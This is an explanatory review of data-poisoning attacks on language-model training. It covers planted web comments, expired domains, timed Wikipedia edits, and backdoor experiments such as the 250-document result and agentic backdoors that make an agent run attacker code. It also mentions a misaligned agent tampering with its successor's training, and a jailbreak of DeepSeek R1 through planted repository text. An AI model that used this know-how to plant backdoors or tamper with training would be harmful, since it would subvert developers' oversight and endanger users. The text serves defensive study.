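# Cyberattacks and Information Warfare Against AI Training and Data Sources

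## How training data reaches a model and where it can be attacked

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and search summaries run on such models. A model gets its abilities from training data, mostly text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. The developer copies that text, stores it, sorts it and feeds it through a cluster of hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model until its predictions fit the data. This process depends on web pages written by strangers, disks often run by other organisations, and cables and machines that must keep working for weeks. An attacker can do harm at any of these points without touching the finished model. The most studied method is data poisoning, which means planting or altering training data to change how a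 model behaves.

### One page on its way to a model

In early 2025 Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages from which many developers build training sets, saved a page of nonsense. The page came from Nepenthes, software that site owners install to trap AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. Nepenthes serves crawlers an endless maze of generated pages. It picks each word based on which words tended to follow the previous ones in some sample text, so the result looks like English but means nothing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, that found this same page, with a timestamp matching the archived copy to the second. It was the only such page found, far too little to matter to any model, but deliberately planted text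 would reach training datasets the same way.

Training data's path to a model begins when it is published. Site owners control their own pages, but outsiders can often add to them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who owns no site and posts comments on other people's pages with ordinary browser-automation tools. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia or buy a domain name that its owner has let lapse. Some datasets store a list of web addresses rather than the files themselves, so whoever buys a lapsed domain on the list controls the content at its addresses. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that about $60 worth of expired domains would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset.

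The next step is crawling. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running its scripts, so the archive omits any text those scripts would load. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) points out that Wikipedia distributes its contents as periodic snapshots. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy for months or years, even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the live site. AI companies also run their own crawlers, which are much harder to study because the companies don't publish what they fetch or keep.

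Text extraction then strips the menus, advertisements and layout code from each page. A reader's comment remains if the extraction software classifies it as part of the main text.

Filtering removes most of what is left. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl. After keeping only English text, its developers removed exact copies, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Blocking known spam and adult sites by address left 39.1 billion. Other developers add rules about form, such as document length, repetition and the share of symbols, and then a classifier, a small model that scores each document for quality. None of these steps tests whether a statement is true. FineWeb's language filter rated the Nepenthes page as English with a confidence of 0.985. Filters also keep or remove whole documents, as Graf and colleagues note, so a comment planted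 under a respectable article is kept or removed with the article.

What remains goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model family whose developers released their data and code, describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. About 76% of that mix by weight comes from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia, according to *SwaFlow* (2026), a later project that reused it. During pretraining, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. They also save checkpoints, partly trained copies from which a run can resume after a failure. Afterwards, no one can open the model and find any one page in it, because each page's contribution is spread across the weights and mixed with that of everything else.

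Post-training uses smaller, selected datasets to turn this raw predictor into an assistant or agent. The Olmo 3 developers trained the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. Most companies keep such data private. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) therefore argue in *AI Integrity*, a report on threats to the most advanced AI systems, that poisoning at this stage mostly requires an insider. Outsiders could still, for example, poison a model that is trained on user feedback by coaxing it into bad answers and then rating those answers highly. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

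A page can also reach the user through retrieval, in which a system looks up web pages or documents while answering and works from their text without changing the model's weights. OpenAI gathers training material with GPTBot, while a separate program, ChatGPT-User, may visit a page when someone asks a question. Blocking GPTBot in robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may fetch, does not necessarily block ChatGPT-User, since OpenAI warns that those rules may not apply to visits a user initiates. An attacker's planted page could therefore affect answers through retrieval as soon as a search finds it, as well as through training, which is slower and uncertain.

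### Corrupted, destroyed or cut off

Security specialists classify harm to information by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data is unaltered, and availability means that people can use data and systems when they need them.

Corrupting sources attacks the integrity of training data, while destroying data mainly attacks its availability. A wiper, which is malicious software that erases data, could strike a web archive, a finished dataset or the checkpoints of a training run in progress. Cutting off the communications or computing that training needs also attacks availability, but the data may be intact and only unusable until the systems are restored. Stealing data or weights breaches confidentiality and is a separate subject, because the owner still has a working copy. Theft can still help with poisoning, because an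 attacker who knows a developer's filters can test planted text against them before publishing it. If the filters are openly released, the attacker doesn't need to steal them.

Machine-learning researchers often use "availability attack" to mean poisoning that worsens a model's overall performance, and Hershkovitz follows this usage. But under the ordinary security definition, this is an attack on integrity, because the attacker altered the data and every machine kept running.

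Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity neglected, but think market incentives already favor protecting availability, because an outage loses a company revenue and customers. This reasoning applies less well to a training run than to a chatbot with paying users, since customers notice an interrupted run only if a new model arrives late. Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks on training infrastructure outside their scope, but call them "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

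### Making a model worse and making it serve someone else

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of attack on integrity. "Sabotage" degrades a model, making it less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. "Subversion" plants particular behaviour in a model so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests.

Sabotage tends to be noticeable because a developer who tests each checkpoint against standard benchmarks should see a drop in ability, although the cause may be harder to find. Public reports may still understate how often sabotage happens because, as Banerjee observes in a separate essay, victims dislike admitting a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one.

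Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion, each harder to defend against than the last. The first is a systematic ideological bias, which affects the model's answers throughout, so evaluators can expose it by asking many political questions. The second is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound software until it meets a certain phrase in a file, and then introduce a security flaw. Ordinary testing misses a backdoor unless the testers happen to use the trigger. As a real-world example, Banerjee and Aarne cite a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories and in 2025 used it to get past the safety training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Their source is an account that the researcher co-wrote.

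The most serious form is a secret loyalty, in which the model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne placed this in the near future because models could not yet scheme on anyone's behalf. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers can already train proof-of-concept versions into models with public weights, and that these versions go undetected by tests of a model's outputs alone. The two works disagree partly because the position paper counts any undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests as a secret loyalty, which is a lower bar than independent scheming. Neither work shows that an outsider could create such a loyalty by planting web pages, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this method is precise enough.

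### Why weights are harder to repair than search results

If a chatbot repeats a false claim that it retrieved from a web page, the operator can find the page and block its domain so that later answers do not draw on it. However, blocking one domain does not affect copies on other sites. The Russian-linked Pravda network, for example, has placed material in Wikipedia as well as on its own sites. Hershkovitz adds that developers may later train a model on retrieved documents, which could embed the false claim in the model's weights.

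If the model learned the claim in training, developers cannot remove it by blocking a web address. Banerjee and Aarne write that developers struggle to trace political bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens, or to remove it without making the model worse in general. Further post-training can suppress the obvious signs but leave subtler patterns. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps only if the poisoned data entered late in the training run.

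The thorough remedy is to remove the poisoned data and retrain from the start, which Graf and colleagues warn may be necessary when pretraining data is poisoned. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the shorter stages attached to it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, compared with about nine days for post-training. The developers estimate the whole run at $2.75 million in rented computing, and Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models. Retraining also requires someone to find the poisoned documents first, because any that remain in the data will be used again.

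### Who might attack

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely to attack integrity, because they have money, patience and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. Next come insiders, who know the filters and can reach private post-training data. The two groups overlap because a state may recruit insiders.

Sources disagree about whether criminals are likely to poison training data. Banerjee and Aarne think this unlikely because ransomware and data theft pay better. Hershkovitz counts criminals among the attackers, with fraud as their motive, and describes a market for poisoning as a paid service, but part of the support for this comes from company blogs and trade websites. The sceptical view seems better founded, but it applies only to poisoning. Criminals remain an obvious threat to the availability of data because ransomware locks it up.

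Activists are already openly trying to poison training data. Zhang and colleagues studied Poison Fountain, a service that gives website owners faulty code and text to feed to crawlers, and traps such as Nepenthes, which mainly waste crawlers' time and bandwidth. The poisoning movement appears small. Of the 3,312 actions against AI that the researchers identified on Reddit, 151 involved data poisoning, and one developer wrote more than half of the posts in the Poison Fountain forum.

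AI agents acting without authorisation are the newest possible attackers. Companies use models to write code and do AI research, including work on later models. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent whose goals have drifted from its developer's could use the access the company gave it to tamper with its successor's training.

### Six measures of scale

Studies of these threats report their results in units that look alike and are not.

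| Measure | What it counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | The attacker's share of training documents, or of training tokens | A training set |
| Inclusion probability | The chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training set | The path from publication through filtering |
| Attack success rate | The share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted | A trained model, usually in a laboratory |
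| Share of false answers | The share of a chatbot's answers that repeat a planted claim | A chatbot in public use |
| Data lost | Files or records erased with no usable copy left | Archives, datasets, checkpoints |
| Training time lost | Work done since the last checkpoint, plus the wait until training resumes | A computing cluster |

A poison rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it is a share of the available documents or of the weighted training mix. Graf and colleagues put Common Crawl at 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's training data, but it carries only about 76% of the weight in the final training mix. A very low rate can still be dangerous, since as few as 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in experiments.

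Inclusion probability is the product of the chances that the attacker can write on the page, that the crawler and extraction software capture the text, and that the filters let it through. If this probability were one in a thousand, an attacker who wanted 100 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 100,000 pages.

These figures cannot be added together to give a total level of danger. Their denominators differ (documents, attempts, tests, answers), and some assume what others are meant to measure. In laboratory tests, for instance, the experimenters put the poison into the training set themselves, so the success rate does not show how often an outsider would manage to get it there. A chatbot's false answer may come from a search result or from a mistake that no attacker caused.

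Erasing a vast archive may delay work by only days if a second copy exists, while a small file of human feedback may be irreplaceable. Developers can also lose training time without an attack. The Olmo 3 developers lost at least a day of a roughly five-day reinforcement-learning stage to unstable runs.

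## Controlled experiments on how much poisoned text changes a model

To measure the effect of poisoned text, researchers add a known amount of it to a clean training set, train a model on the mixture, and compare it with a model trained the same way without the poison. To test for a backdoor, they give both models some prompts that contain the trigger and similar prompts that do not. They use the responses to the prompts with the trigger to calculate the attack success rate, and the other responses to check whether the bad behaviour also appears without the trigger. Most researchers also run ordinary benchmarks to check whether the poison has damaged the model's general abilities.

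A random number called the seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training documents. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce backdoors of very different strength. Pretraining even a small model can take days on expensive chips, so researchers can often afford only a few seeds per setting, and sometimes only one.

All these experiments start with the poison already in the training set, so they show only how much of it a model needs.

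### Early experiments with a fixed share of poison

Early studies measured the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poison, then post-trained them on clean data to make chatbots. They tried to plant four behaviours: writing nonsense, revealing the contents of the prompt, expressing a biased belief, and obeying harmful requests. The backdoor for harmful requests mostly disappeared during post-training, but the other three persisted measurably. The nonsense backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

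*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports 2024 experiments with falsehoods that had no trigger. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the original, but the two groups scored similarly on standard medical benchmarks.

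Measuring poison as a percentage made large models look safer than small ones, because developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage means more poison. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 12 million poisoned tokens for a training set of 12 billion tokens and 260 million for one of 260 billion. Yiming Zhang's group could not check whether the amount of poison has to grow with the training set, because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

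### The 250-document result

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also trained models on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the clean text and ran each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents with three seeds.

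The poisoned text was meant to make the model write nonsense after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as a success if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

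The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack was no weaker on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had by then processed far more clean text.

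Experiments that used less compute tested whether this held under other conditions. The researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They also added the same poison to copies from about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through Pythia's original training. It worked about equally well each time, so the clean text a model has already learned from seems to give it little protection. A poisoned copy scored within one percentage point of an unpoisoned one on eight standard benchmarks.

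Training software feeds text to the model in batches and updates the weights after each batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In the timing test, which used batches made up entirely of poison, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 sequences each, or some 4,000 sequences. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of spreading the poison across batches. The broader finding is that the number needed hardly changes with the size of the training set.

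### How clean training weakens a backdoor

Further pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor, but slowly. In one test, Souly and colleagues poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and then completed the run on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, though they had too few test cases to explain why.

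The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this during clean training, but the real trigger still worked some of the time. This would have made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

Training aimed at the behaviour itself had a much stronger effect. To imitate safety training, the researchers gave the poisoned Pythia model 2,000 examples in which a question in German received an answer in English, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. They had also planted the same behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a finished model further on their own examples. About 100 corrective examples cut the success rate in that model to below 30%.

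A developer would get this benefit only by happening to train against the behaviour the attacker chose. That is plausible for harmful requests, which every large developer trains models to refuse, but less so for an unusual behaviour that nobody expects. Still, the 250-document result describes a model only as it is straight after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic post-training.

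### Backdoors that survive into a working agent

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, using the same three kinds of post-training stages as Olmo 3. They counted the attack as successful if the agent wrote a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

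The researchers tried two types of trigger. An ordinary-text trigger is wording that already occurs on the target's computers, so the target's own request can set off the backdoor. A rare trigger is an odd string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The ordinary-text trigger was much stronger. It also worked on variations that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general pattern.

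The headline figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because many users may run an agent many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This measure gives much higher numbers than a single try does, as in the results after all post-training.

| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger: at least one hit in 32 tries | Range between seeds | Ordinary-text trigger: single try | Rare trigger: at least one hit in 32 tries | Rare trigger: single try |
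|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The ordinary-text trigger worked on the largest model about half the time, even in a single try. With the rare trigger, successes clustered on certain prompts. In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.0% of single tries succeeded. If every try had been equally likely to succeed, about 73% of prompts would have had a success within 32 tries, but only 20% did. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching many different requests than from repeating one request many times.

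Post-training made the model respond to this backdoor's trigger more often. Just after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the ordinary-text trigger on an average of 30% of prompts in 32 tries, with the three seeds ranging from 1% to 85%. After training on example answers, the average was 92%, and the later stages barely changed it. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the pretrained model had already learned the link between trigger and command but not the format in which an agent receives requests, and that it could act on the link once clean examples had taught it the format.

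Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right command-line program in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They never produced the attacker's command on those tasks, which contained no trigger. On a second set of prompts, which matched the rare-trigger tests but left out the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries. The clean models never produced it, with or without a trigger, which is good evidence that the poison caused the behaviour.

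The backdoor lasted through three stages of clean post-training, which addresses the main objection to the 250-document result. However, those stages were small. For the largest model, they took about 17 hours on eight chips or fewer, and the reinforcement learning used only 200 training tasks, whereas Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days on a much larger cluster. None of the stages targeted the planted behaviour, unlike the German questions with English answers. Training agents to refuse suspicious downloads might weaken the backdoor considerably, but Hu and colleagues did not try this.

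### A fixed number or a fixed share

At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the poison in the main agent experiments came to 100 million tokens, spread over about 500,000 short documents. That is roughly 240 times as much text as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also trained models with smaller doses to test whether less poison would work. Their lowest dose for the rare trigger at 4 billion parameters was 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens out of 100 billion. This is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens Souly and colleagues used, but it was spread over 2,500 documents because the agent study's documents averaged only about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' study.

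| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Nonsense after the trigger, measured before post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | The same |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary-text trigger | 250 | about 50,000 | 0.00005% | No hits in 32 tries per prompt |
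| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | A hit on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | A hit on 0.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | A hit on 20.0% |

About the same amount of poisoned text produced a reliable backdoor in one study and a barely detectable one in the other. The weaker backdoor worked on 14 of 1,000 prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. The planted behaviours differed in difficulty, and only the agents went through post-training before the test. In the agent study, 250 documents had no effect, but this doesn't contradict the earlier result either, because those documents held only about an eighth as much text.

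The agent experiments do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text matters. Increasing the poison twentyfold, from 2,500 to 50,000 documents, did not strengthen the attack, but a further tenfold increase made it far stronger. Hu and colleagues attribute the unexpected order of the two low results to chance, because each came from a single seed. In another set of single runs, they trained each model size on a different amount of text and planted 50,000 documents with the rare trigger. After post-training, the attack's success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model and 20.8% for the middle one, while the 4-billion-parameter run with the same number of poisoned documents gave 0.8%. Neither number nor share explains the peak at the middle size, because the number was constant and the share fell steadily as the models grew. Differences between seeds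 might explain it, since the rare trigger's success rate at the full 0.1% dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three otherwise identical runs.

How the poison was written also mattered a great deal. Hu and colleagues tested two styles of poisoned document at the same 0.1% share. On the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, one style reached 92.7% and the other 3.2%. Any estimate of how much poison an attacker needs therefore assumes some skill in writing it, and a weak attack failing in a laboratory does not show that a larger or better-written one would fail.

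*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how much a model's predictions on clean text worsen as the share of poisoned training text, ε, rises. Under the smoothness assumptions usual in such theories, the damage grows with ε², so halving the share of poison cuts the damage to a quarter. In the small language models trained for the paper, the damage instead grew roughly as ε raised to a non-integer power that changed with model size and training time.

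To explain this, the researchers solve a much simpler problem exactly. A learner has to estimate many separate quantities, and each training example carries information about only one of them. Some clean examples have extremely large values that carry useful information. The learner caps large values at a limit τ. A higher limit keeps more of that information but gives each poisoned example more influence, so the researchers choose the limit that does the least damage overall. The outcome depends on the amount of clean data for each quantity.

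When clean data is scarce, each quantity has only a handful of clean examples, so one poisoned example can outweigh them and shift the estimate by an amount of order τ, for a squared error of order τ². The share of poison, ε, determines only how many of the quantities are affected, so the total damage from poison is proportional to ετ². When clean data is ample, every quantity has many clean examples and some poisoned ones. The poison then shifts each estimate by only about ετ, and the squared error is proportional to (ετ)².

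With the best choice of τ, the damage grows with the share of poison, ε, as ε^(q/(q+2)) when clean data is scarce and as ε^(2−2/q) when it is ample. A larger q means extreme values are rarer. For q = 2, cutting the share of poison to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth when clean data is scarce, because the damage grows as ε^½, and to a hundredth when clean data is ample, because it grows as ε.

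This reasoning suggests why a fixed number of documents was enough for Souly and colleagues. Their trigger was a phrase that does not occur in normal text, so even billions of additional clean tokens did not show the model what should follow it. Pages planted to spread a false claim about a common subject, such as vaccines, have to compete with the many accurate pages already in the training set. The attacker's share of the text on that subject should therefore matter, and it may be much larger than the attacker's share of the whole training set. An obscure subject with few pages would fall between these two cases.

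Applying the theory to backdoors is an inference, because Halder and colleagues measure general quality rather than attack success. They also present the link between the problem they solved and real language models as a hypothesis. A direct test would hold the number of planted documents fixed and vary the number of accurate documents on the same subject. Neither pretraining study did this, since both added clean text of all kinds.

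In another theoretical study, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) start from the 250-document result and ask how strong a trigger must be, meaning how much it changes the input, when the share of poisoned data is small. They compare two versions of a simple classifier. If the classifier's internal features are fixed in advance, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its size means the trigger must be ten times stronger. If the classifier learns its own features, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about three times stronger, because training builds a detector for it. They confirmed the pattern on artificial data and small image datasets, but not on language models. The result helps explain why tiny shares of poison can work, but it does not by itself imply that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, since the trigger must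 still get stronger as the share falls.

### Larger models and subtler behaviour

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times that size. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up about 0.000007% of the mix, but nobody has published such a test. Developers now also train on far more text per parameter. Souly and colleagues used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, and only for their two smaller model sizes, while Olmo 3's mix provides more than 180 for its 32-billion-parameter model.

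The evidence is mixed on whether size itself makes a model more vulnerable. In the main runs of the agent experiments, attack success rose steeply with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. But the ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap, so only the 4-billion-parameter model clearly differed from the others. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they trained models on planted web comments that favoured one name over a rival. After instruction tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its bias from pretraining, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

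These results may be compatible. The planted comments had no trigger, so ordinary instruction examples could affect the same choice between names and push the model back towards a normal answer. The agents' clean examples contained nothing that contradicted the link between trigger and command. A larger model may therefore retain a rare association better when nothing corrects it, but also lose a general bias more readily when clean examples counter it. Nobody has tested both kinds of poison on the same models, so this is only a possible explanation.

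The backdoor experiments also planted narrow behaviours, such as writing nonsense, switching language or producing one fixed command. Researchers choose these in large part because they are easy to detect automatically. Hu and colleagues mention a more worrying case that they did not test, in which a coding agent adds subtle security flaws suited to each program it works on. The model would have to learn a goal and apply it to new situations. That could take much more poison than a fixed command, or the behaviour might not survive post-training.

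### Poisoned post-training data and checkpoints

Post-training datasets are smaller and easier to experiment on, so researchers have varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data more thoroughly at this stage. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with published weights, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. When they increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to produce the German behaviour with a success rate above 80% across the same range of harmless data.

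The required number of poisoned examples is "near-constant" because it rises slightly as the dataset grows. The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results in which this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number by only three or four. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

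Other choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest value. In the Llama training, poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout. Those placed at the beginning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed weakened their effect, which had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

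*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that secretly adds an unauthorised action to its normal work. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This is several times the number that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to switch language, so the fixed number of poisoned examples needed seems to depend on the behaviour and the training method. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

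The proportion of poisoned examples still affected how well a backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models in Pallakonda and colleagues' runs also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them much easier to catch. When clean examples were at least as numerous, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts. An attacker who supplies only part of a developer's data would rarely come close to poisoning half of it. The limit matters more to someone who builds and publishes a complete poisoned model.

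*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), by Microsoft security researchers, describes how companies that build coding agents are at risk from suppliers of both post-training datasets and model checkpoints, since poison in either can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. An attacker who poisons a dataset relies on the developer's training to install the backdoor, and the thresholds above apply. If the attacker supplies a poisoned checkpoint instead, the training is already done, and the attacker can use as much poison as the backdoor requires and test the result before anyone downloads it.

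## Simulations of how much planted web text survives into a training set

Planted text has to get past crawlers and filters before a model can learn from it. Researchers can estimate how likely it is to get through without harming anyone. They insert text into their own copies of pages that a crawler has already saved, then run those copies through the software that developers use to prepare training data.

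### Expired domains and timed edits

Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do so in practice.

The first attack was to buy expired domains listed in image datasets. For tens of dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled at least one image in ten thousand in each of the ten datasets the researchers examined. To test whether so few images would matter, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time.

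The second attack was to time false edits to land just before Wikipedia's snapshots, which copied articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that about one English article in fifteen could have carried a false edit into a snapshot. Their estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they checked. They expected edit limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

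Carlini and colleagues poisoned no public data, although Hershkovitz lists their work among "real-world" cases of poisoning. They did not edit Wikipedia, and the domains they bought returned only error messages. They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and begun to serve different images, and found only a domain speculator showing advertisements.

After Carlini and colleagues issued their warning, the maintainers of six datasets published a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download program to check these hashes. The check stops the attack but discards much harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Three datasets released after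 the warning came without hashes.

The Wikipedia estimate applies to the old snapshots, which the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks as deprecated. The page also offers a new kind of export. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the engineers give reliable service as their reason for the change. Nobody has published an estimate for the new export.

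### Following a comment through the filters

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo 3 models, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues therefore studied a route that reaches ordinary websites, which is to post comments on them. Their method, HALFLIFE, measures the three parts of the inclusion probability one at a time:

P(inclusion) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(page passes the filters)

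Each term after the first counts only the pages that passed the stage before it.

For the first term, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in their copies of these pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text extractor that Dolma 3's developers used. The extractor kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. For the third, they applied Dolma 3's filters in order, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction rounds this to 0.15%. The third term combines three filtering steps, and the table follows a million crawled pages through all of them.

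| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Most of these losses had little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned copies. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. A comment of a few dozen words barely changes a whole page's score. The average survival rate therefore understates the chances of an attacker who picks suitable pages. For example, the language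 filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, but an attacker who comments only on English pages would lose almost none of them at that step.

### What 190,000 attempts would achieve

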